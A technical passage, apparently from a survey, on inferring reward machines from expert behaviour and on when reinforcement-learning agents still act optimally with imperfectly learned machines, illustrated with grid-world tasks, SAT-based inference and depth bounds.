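| breaking a decoration while carrying coffee | 0 | −1 |

The shaped machine rewards the pickup and gives nothing for the delivery, yet the expert behaves the same way, because it now hurries to the office to stop the small penalties. The two machines give different rewards as soon as the agent picks up coffee, so they are not equivalent on attainable sequences.

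Cao and colleagues show that also observing the expert under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can determine the rewards up to a constant. With γ = 0.5, for example, the shaped machine gives the expert only a fifth of the original incentive to deliver quickly, and the expert's action probabilities change. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to continuous environments and finds the same two gaps when the expert is observed in only one environment: potential shaping, and rewards for events the expert never meets.

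### The search for a machine

The method of Shehab and colleagues is based on the observation that if the expert acts differently in the same position after two label sequences, those sequences must lead to different machine states. They call such a pair of sequences a negative example.

The main task is a patrol of four rooms, A, B, C and D, on a 4 by 4 grid. When the expert is in room B, it heads for C if it has already visited A, but for A if it started in B. The sequences "A, B" and "B" therefore form a negative example. A learner with reward traces would get this information only at the end of a patrol.

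The learner passes these pairs to a SAT solver, with one true-or-false variable for each possible edge. The solver must give every state exactly one edge per label and ensure that the two sequences in every negative example lead to different states. As in exact JIRP, the learner looks for the smallest machine that fits. A four-state machine for the patrol has 16 edges, each with four possible targets, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations. A separate step then finds rewards that make the expert's policy optimal.

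An optional rule prevents a repeated label from changing the machine state a second time. On the patrol task, it reduced the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264. But it excludes some legitimate tasks, such as the earlier driving task, in which the car must stop for exactly one time unit.

### How much history is enough

Shehab and colleagues prove that the learned machine is policy-equivalent to the designer's if the learner knows the expert's behaviour after all label sequences of up to |S| × u_max² steps. Here |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper limit on the number of machine states. The proof uses a *synchronised product*, which runs the learned machine H and the designer's machine D side by side on the same sequence:

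1. Suppose H fits all the data up to this depth but wrongly sends two longer sequences to the same state. Both end in the same position, where the expert acts differently after each.
2. The product has at most |S| × u_max² combinations of position, state of H and state of D. As in the simpler argument for JIRP, cutting out every loop between repeated combinations brings both sequences within the depth limit without changing where they end.
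3. The expert's actions depend only on its position and the state of D, so it still acts differently after the two shortened sequences. They form a negative example that the solver already had, but H sends both to one state. That is a contradiction.

For the patrol, the limit is 16 × 4² = 256 steps.

In practice, far less was enough. The table shows the results when the learner had the expert's exact action probabilities. The paper gives the bound only for the patrol, and the others follow from the formula and the size of the true machine. In the stacking tasks, a robot has to arrange three blocks into a given sequence of configurations, and "stack-avoid" adds a forbidden configuration.

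| Task | True states | Depth bound | Depth used | Machines that fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patrol | 4 | 256 | 6 | 6, all renamings of the true one |
| patrol with a hallway | 4 | 144 | 9 | only renamings of the true one |
| stack | 3 | 540 | 9 | 2, both renamings of the true one |
| stack-avoid, limit of 3 states | 4 | 960 | 8 | only renamings of one smaller machine |
| stack-avoid, limit of 4 states | 4 | 960 | 8 | more than 1,000 |

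The patrol machine has four states. With the initial state fixed, the other three can swap names in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. Once only these renamings are left, deeper data cannot change the answer, because the true machine always fits the data and so does every renaming of it.

These results clearly show recovery of the machine's edges, but not of its full structure. The solver's count leaves out rewards, which potential shaping can still change. The learner could recover the edges because each cell or configuration has exactly one label and the agent can meet every label at every stage. On the standard office map, many edges would remain undetermined, as they do for JIRP.

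### A success state that looks like a failure state

The true stack-avoid machine has separate states for success and failure. After success, the robot gets a reward of 1 at every step. If it builds the forbidden configuration, it gets 0.2 once and then nothing. In either state its actions no longer affect its reward, so it moves at random.

The smaller machine merges these two states and can still reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly by giving the whole value of success at once. The experiments use γ = 0.99, so an endless reward of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the merged machine can give 100 on success and 0.2 on failure. Reward traces would separate the two states at the next step, but no amount of observed behaviour can distinguish them.

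Shehab and colleagues' definition of policy equivalence implies that deeper data would not be enough for the learner to recover the four-state machine uniquely, although they suggest that the learner needs such data. The expert acts identically in the two end states, so no negative example can separate them. The three-state machine with an unreachable fourth state added also fits data of any depth.

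### Learning from a limited number of demonstrations

The published version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), also covers learners that have only a sample of the expert's behaviour. These learners must estimate the action probabilities, and chance differences between estimates can look like negative examples. They therefore accept a pair of sequences as a negative example only when the difference is statistically clear. With nine actions, as in the stacking tasks, and an error limit of 5%, detecting a total difference of 1 between the two sets of probabilities requires about 80 visits to the same configuration after each sequence, and detecting a difference of 0.2 requires nearly 2,000.

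The table shows how many three-state machines still fitted after different numbers of 20-step demonstrations. Each machine is counted twice because the names of two of its states can be swapped.

| Demonstrations | Stack | Stack-avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

In the stack task, a million demonstrations eliminated the last rival, which had one wrong edge that returned the machine to an earlier stage. In stack-avoid, a rival survived that does not record the robot's failure. After the first correct configuration, it stays at the same stage when the forbidden configuration occurs. The expert's behaviour exposes this error only if the robot fails and then happens to return to a configuration where the difference shows. Such demonstrations are rare because the robot moves at random after failing.

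In a harder test, a simulated robot arm had to touch a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order, and the demonstrations came from a trained neural network instead of an exactly optimal policy. From a million demonstrations, the learner extracted between 882 and 1,472 negative examples, depending on the error limit, of which 1.4% to 1.9% were false. No machine satisfied them all, so the group used a MAX-SAT solver to satisfy as many as possible. Two different machines tied for the best fit, and removing the false examples by hand gave the same two. The true machine satisfies every genuine example, so it must be one of them, but the data could not distinguish the two.

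The last data set, from thirsty mice exploring a maze of 127 locations in the dark, had no true machine. The learner received 200 trajectories of 22 steps. With a limit of two states, it found a single machine, which separates the time before reaching the water from the time after. This machine is plausible but fits poorly. The distance between its policy and the observed one was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for random movement.

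### When the labels are unknown too

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also removes the labels. The learner sees only which cells the expert visits and how the expert acts after each sequence of cells, so it has to work out which cells share a label as well as how the machine reacts to each label. For the patrol, this raises the number of combinations from 4.3 billion to about 4.6 × 10¹⁸.

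The proof is almost the same, except that each machine in the synchronised product reads the current cell through its own labelling function. The number of combinations of cell and machine states doesn't change, so the sufficient depth is again |S| × u_max², or 256 for the patrol.

Given exact behaviour up to depth 9, the patrol task had 36 solutions. They all had the same machine and the same division of the grid into rooms, and differed only in how they named the states (six ways) and the labels (six ways). In a second task, a robot moves between a pickup and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. That task had 12 solutions, which also differed only in naming.

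This is a stronger result than recovering the edges alone, although the counts imply that the solver worked with exactly four labels. With a fifth, it could have split a room between two labels that had the same effect. The method also cannot recover what a label means, or detect an event that affects neither the machine's state nor its rewards, such as mail in the coffee task.

### Choosing which histories to examine

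The number of cell sequences grows exponentially with depth, and the group found it impractical to use all of them beyond depth 10. Their active learner starts with complete data to a small depth and collects candidate machines that fit. It then looks for pairs of longer sequences that some candidates send to the same state and others to different states, preferably with an even split. The learner queries the expert's action after each sequence. If the actions differ, it discards the candidates that send both sequences to the same state. Matching actions rule out no candidates, because an expert can act identically in two different machine states.

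On the patrol task, the active learner started from depth 6, where 1,152 solutions remained, and examined up to 250 pairs at each further depth.

| | All sequences | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Depth reached | 9 | 13 |
| Sequences of cells | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Negative examples | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for negative examples | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

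The active learner needed about 37 times fewer sequences and 1,400 times fewer negative examples. The second figure overstates the advantage, because the exhaustive method passed the solver only a random sample of up to 5,000 negative examples for each of the 16 cells, and so recovered the machine from at most 80,000. The active learner mainly saves on the sequences it has to collect and store. Time fell only by half, because the active learner spent 2,350 seconds on the initial problem at depth 6.

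Shehab and colleagues also report how often the active learner succeeded, which few papers on reward machines do. When it compared 200 candidates at a time, 96.6% of 30 runs had only the 36 correct solutions left by depth 13, as did 83.3% of runs with 100 candidates. Learners that chose pairs at random still had 378 solutions on average. On the pickup task, all 15 runs with 100 candidates succeeded by depth 12, while random selection had made no useful progress by depth 20.

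These rates depend on an expert that can report its exact action probabilities after any sequence of cells, which is comparable to requiring the exact teacher that REMAP needs. The active learner stops only when all remaining solutions are renamings of one machine, so it would never stop in a task like stack-avoid with a limit of four states.

### Behaviour compared with reward traces

| What the learner has to determine | From reward traces | From behaviour and labels | From behaviour and cells |
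|---|---|---|---|
| edges for labels that cannot occur | open | open | open |
| rewards on attainable sequences | fixed | open to potential shaping | open to potential shaping |
| two end states | separate if their rewards differ | separate if the expert acts differently | separate if the expert acts differently |
| which cells share a label | known in advance | known in advance | fixed only where it affects behaviour |

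Skalse and colleagues provide a general way to rank such sources. If one kind of data can be computed from another, it cannot distinguish any rewards that the other cannot. In a known environment that the agent can observe fully, the rewards on attainable sequences determine the expert's policy. Complete reward traces are therefore at least as informative as complete behaviour, and the coffee and stack-avoid examples show that they can be more informative. The smallest policy-equivalent machine is never larger than the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards, and it can be smaller.

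The ranking no longer holds when part of the environment is hidden. In the cookie domain, a learner cannot tell from rewards alone that the agent must remember the button. An expert with a perfect machine would act differently in the hallway after pressing the button, so a learner could infer the missing state from its behaviour. Shehab and colleagues note that an agent may need memory for hidden information as well as for the stages of a task, but their proofs cover only the stages.

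## Why a policy can be optimal with the wrong machine, and when it fails

ISA's gem automata covered only one order, and DeepSynth's automata were too large. Neither matched the designers' machines, but the agents that used them still reached their goals. A short proof shows why some differences can never affect a policy. Other differences change the predicted rewards, and how much harm this does depends on what the agent uses the machine for.

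### From equal rewards to equal policies

Suppose that a learned machine H and the designer's machine D are equivalent on attainable sequences. An optimal policy for one is then optimal for the other:

1. The agent chooses each action based on a pair, the environment state and the machine state. As Toro Icarte and colleagues point out in their longer paper on reward machines, these pairs are the states of an ordinary decision process. Such a process has an optimal policy that depends only on the current pair, and an agent that remembers more of the episode cannot do better.
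2. The reward machine does not affect how the agent moves. A fixed policy therefore produces the same episodes with the same probabilities, whether H or D pays the rewards.
3. Every one of those episodes has an attainable label sequence, so H and D pay the same reward at each step. Any policy therefore has the same expected return (total discounted reward) under both machines.
4. Take a policy that is optimal for H. If another policy earned more under D, it would also earn more under H, which is impossible. The first policy is therefore optimal for D as well.

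This is why JIRP can guarantee an optimal policy without guaranteeing the designer's machine. The argument depends on the agent observing the whole environment state. The agent does not observe all of it in the cookie domain, so a machine there can predict every reward and still lack memory that the agent needs.

### Errors that cost nothing

An agent can often manage with less than equal rewards on every attainable sequence. The following condition does not come from the papers, but it takes only one line to prove. Let V_H(π) and V_D(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under the two machines, and let π* be optimal for D. Suppose that H pays the correct rewards in every episode that π* can produce, and that in all other episodes its total is never higher than D's. Then, for every policy π,

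V_H(π) ≤ V_D(π) ≤ V_D(π*) = V_H(π*).

So π* is also optimal for H. Any other policy that is optimal for H reaches the same value, so by the first inequality it is also optimal for D.

A gem automaton that recognises only one order of collection gives no reward when the agent collects the gems in either of the other two orders. This is harmless on a map where the recognised order is the shortest, but on other maps the agent takes more steps than necessary.

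The agent also discovers overestimated rewards more easily than underestimated ones. If H assigns a reward where D assigns none, the agent has a reason to go there and will discover the error. The error can persist when H assigns too little reward, because the agent then has a reason to stay away.

An agent that uses H only as memory and learns from the real rewards needs H to let it behave optimally with one fixed action for each pair of environment state and machine state. H can do this even if it predicts rewards badly.

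### Illustration: coffee and office in one cell

In this invented example, coffee and the office never share a cell on the training maps, so no trace shows which state the machine should move to when both events occur at once. The same was true of the first ten grids in one of ISA's map sets.

On a new map, the office is three steps from the start, and its cell also contains a coffee machine. A second coffee machine is two steps from the start in the opposite direction, five steps from the office. The designer's reward machine gives a reward of 1 as soon as the agent enters the office cell.

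An automaton learned by ISA would probably have an edge from u0 to u1 on "coffee". The double label satisfies that condition, so the automaton moves to u1 and predicts a reward of 0 where the true reward is 1. The RPNI variant in JIRP instead sends every unseen label to a sink.

The outcomes below assume that the machine no longer changes and that it reads every label, including repeats.

| Agent | Plan | Result |
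|---|---|---|
| has the designer's machine | go straight to the office | success after 3 steps |
| has the ISA automaton and plans with its rewards | enter the office cell, step out and come back, for a reward at step 5 | success after 3 steps, sooner than predicted |
| has the ISA automaton and always heads for the nearest coffee first | second coffee machine, then the office | success after 7 steps |
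| has the machine with the sink and plans with its rewards | none, because every route to the office ends in the sink | no reason to move |

The missing edge doesn't hurt the second agent's performance, because the agent heads in the right direction, though for the wrong reason, and the environment ends the episode when it arrives. The third agent behaves like ISA's hierarchical method. With the hand-written automaton, it could choose a separate edge for "coffee and office", but with the learned one it can choose only "coffee".

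### Illustration: a bridge without its second wood stage

The second invented example uses the bridge task of Xu and colleagues, in which the agent needs wood, iron, wood again and then the factory. The training map is a four-cell corridor with iron, start, wood and factory in that order.

Every route from the iron to the factory crosses the wood, so in every trace, an agent that collects wood and then iron collects wood again before it reaches the factory. A minimal learner therefore drops the second wood stage and returns the chain "wood, iron, factory", which has one state fewer than the designer's machine. It cannot drop the first wood stage, because an agent that fetches the iron first and then crosses the wood to the factory gets no reward.

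The two machines are equivalent on everything attainable in this corridor, so by the proof above, the missed stage does not make the policy worse. The table shows what happens if the map changes but the machine is kept.

| Map | Best route with the designer's machine | Agent that plans with the learned machine's rewards | Agent that uses the learned machine only as memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| original corridor | 6 steps | the same 6 steps | the same 6 steps |
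| with a new two-step passage from the iron to the factory | 6 steps, ignoring the passage | takes the passage, arrives after 5 steps and gets nothing | can learn the 6-step route |
| factory moved next to the iron: factory, iron, start, wood | 8 steps | arrives after 4 steps and gets nothing | cannot succeed with fixed actions |

On the map with the passage, the learned machine is no longer equivalent to the designer's on attainable sequences, but it is still sufficient for the optimal policy. An agent that learns from real rewards discovers that taking the passage earns no reward. It can then return through the wood without remembering that it did so.

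On the third map, the agent has to move right through the start cell to fetch the second piece of wood, then left through it to reach the factory. The learned machine is in the same state both times, so the agent cannot tell which way to go.

### What ISA's experiments show about other tasks and maps

In their conference paper on ISA, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested transfer between tasks by having the agent learn all three office tasks together. The agent kept a table of action values for every combination of task, grid and automaton state, and used experience from one task to update the tables of the others.

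These agents converged faster than agents that learned each task separately. They also recovered faster when a late change of automaton erased their tables. But ISA still learned a new automaton for each task, so the tasks shared only experience of the grids. The results therefore do not show whether an automaton learned for one task would help with another.

The journal paper comes closer to transfer between maps because all maps in a set share one automaton. An agent that succeeds early on an easy map can use the resulting automaton on harder ones. For the visit task with episodes of 250 steps, fewer than half of the 20 runs produced an automaton in time when the set had ten maps, while all 20 did when it had 50.

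However, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues scored the policies on the same maps they used for learning, and never on a map with a new combination of events, as in the coffee illustration.

The WaterWorld experiments are better evidence that the automata work in new situations. The balls start each episode with random positions and directions, so the agent keeps meeting new arrangements. On all three colour tasks, agents with learned automata performed very similarly to agents with handcrafted ones. This is still a mild test, because the agent sees the moving balls overlap in many combinations during training and probably meets few new labels later.

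ISA also transfers skills from each automaton to the next. The hierarchical method stores its policies by edge condition, such as "coffee and not office", and can reuse a policy when its condition reappears. For a new condition, it copies the policy whose condition shares the most required events. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues ignore forbidden events in this comparison because they usually serve only to keep two edges from applying at once. A policy for reaching coffee therefore remains useful even if it was learned with a wrong automaton.

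### Why relabelled experience is more sensitive

QRM and JIRP relabel experience. After each step, they also update the tables for machine states the agent is not in, and these extra updates rely on the machine's predictions.

In a fully observed environment, a learner with one table entry for each pair of environment state and machine state can learn an optimal policy with the wrong machine, as long as that machine is equivalent to the designer's on attainable sequences. Entries for pairs that can never occur may be wrong, but these errors do not spread to the entries for possible pairs, which are updated only from other possible pairs.

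Below that grade, relabelling can write false rewards into entries that matter. On the bridge map with the passage, suppose the agent goes through the passage to the factory before collecting anything. The learned machine predicts a reward of 1 for the same move if the agent had wood and iron, so QRM raises the value of the passage for the stage where it has both. When the agent later makes the move with wood and iron, it gets a reward of 0.

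If the learner uses the real reward for the current stage, as JIRP does, relabelled updates raise the passage's value and the other updates lower it. With a share p of relabelled updates, the value settles around p. At the iron, the agent prefers the passage whenever p is greater than the discount factor γ. Since each unrewarded trip through the passage lowers p, the agent may switch back and forth between the routes. ISA's version of QRM takes even the current reward from the automaton, so with a fixed automaton the passage would keep its false value.

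In the experiments with hidden rooms, LRM+DQRM, which relabels experience, learned faster than LRM+DDQN but was less stable with machines from tabu search. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest that tabu search probably found worse machines than local search, and that a poor machine should hurt QRM more because QRM exploits the machine's structure.

The separate solver test supports the first reason, although the differences were small. With at most ten states and a million steps of data, the machines found by tabu search had an average cost 2.4% higher than those found by local search in the cookie domain, 0.9% higher in the two-keys domain and equal in the symbol domain.

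The second reason is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it, because it did not also test either learner with a hand-written perfect machine. The ISA experiments in WaterWorld included that control. QRM did worse than the hierarchical method even with handcrafted automata, so errors in the learned automata could not explain the gap.

Relabelling can also fail with a perfect machine if part of the environment is hidden. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce this problem by skipping machine states in which the new label should be impossible. For example, they do not use the sight of a cookie in the green room to update the state for "cookie in blue". This filter does not help with the invisible force that pulls the agent down, because the same labels are possible with the force on or off. The agent would therefore use moves made against the force to update its policy for when the force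 is off.

### Which use needs which grade

None of these papers sorts the uses of a reward machine by how accurate the machine must be for each. The requirements below follow from the arguments above and assume exact labels and a fully observed environment.

| Use of the learned machine | Grade it needs |
|---|---|
| memory, with real rewards | sufficient for the policy |
| relabelling of experience | equivalent on attainable sequences |
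| reward shaping | none of the four for the final policy, if the memory is adequate and the endings are right |
| transfer to a known map | equivalent on the sequences attainable on that map |
| transfer to an unknown map | fully equivalent |
| reading by people | same structure, or fully equivalent if the reader first reduces both machines to their smallest form |

The two transfer rows apply when the agent relies on the machine's rewards. An agent that uses the machine only as memory on the new map may need less than those rows require, as the bridge example shows.

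Reward shaping gives the agent a bonus for progress through the machine. ISA uses potential-based shaping, where the potential Φ(u) of a state u is the number of automaton states minus the distance from u to success.

Over an episode, the shaping bonuses cancel out except for the first and last potentials, so errors in the middle of the machine affect how fast the agent learns but not which policy is best. Errors at the end are more serious. The conference paper sets the shaping term to −100 for a move into the failure state, so a false edge to that state could drive the agent away from a good route.

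Even the correct machine can produce unhelpful bonuses. In the hand-written coffee automaton, the start state u0 has a direct edge to success, so u0 and u1 are both one edge away from it. If ISA measures distance by the shortest path, then with γ = 0.99 the bonus for picking up coffee, γΦ(u1) − Φ(u0), is 0.99 × 3 − 3 = −0.03. Where coffee and office are in separate cells, the agent is therefore penalised for taking the only available path, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found that it learned more slowly. If ISA uses the longest path instead, the bonus is 0.97.

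An automaton without the direct edge would give 0.97 under either rule, so on ordinary maps it would guide the agent better than the correct automaton does under the shortest-path rule.

A person needs much more from the learned machine than the agent does. The agent behaves perfectly in the original corridor, but someone who inspected its bridge machine would conclude that one piece of wood is enough to build the bridge. The ISA and LRM papers do not test whether people can understand or check the learned machines.

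### Relearning and its limits

One could reply to these examples that the learner will repair its machine. On the bridge map with the passage, the learned machine predicts a reward at the factory, but the agent gets none. ISA and JIRP would store that trace as a counterexample and relearn the machine, until the second wood stage reappears.

After the machine is repaired, the agent may have to relearn its policy too. QRM in ISA resets all its tables after each new automaton, and LRM also starts a new policy from scratch. In one run of the coffee task, ISA learned an automaton around episode 300. The hierarchical agent recovered quickly because it had kept its policies for individual edges, while the QRM agent needed more episodes.

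Whether the learner corrects a wrong machine also depends on what it counts as a counterexample. LRM searches for a new machine only when it encounters a label it has not seen in that situation, so a wrong reward with a familiar label does not trigger a search. Even after a search, LRM replaces the old machine only if the new one scores better on LRM's objective.

Once learning has stopped, counterexamples no longer change the machine, so the bridge agent takes the passage on every trip and never earns the reward. The same can happen while the learner is still running if it no longer receives a reward or success signal, because it then has nothing to compare its predictions with.

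A learned machine that gives too little reward can prevent relearning even when the learner and the rewards are still available. In the coffee example, the agent whose machine leads to a sink has no reason to visit the office cell, so only random actions could take it there. ISA's agents choose a random action 10% of the time during training, so they would eventually enter the cell by accident, but an agent that always follows its finished policy would not.
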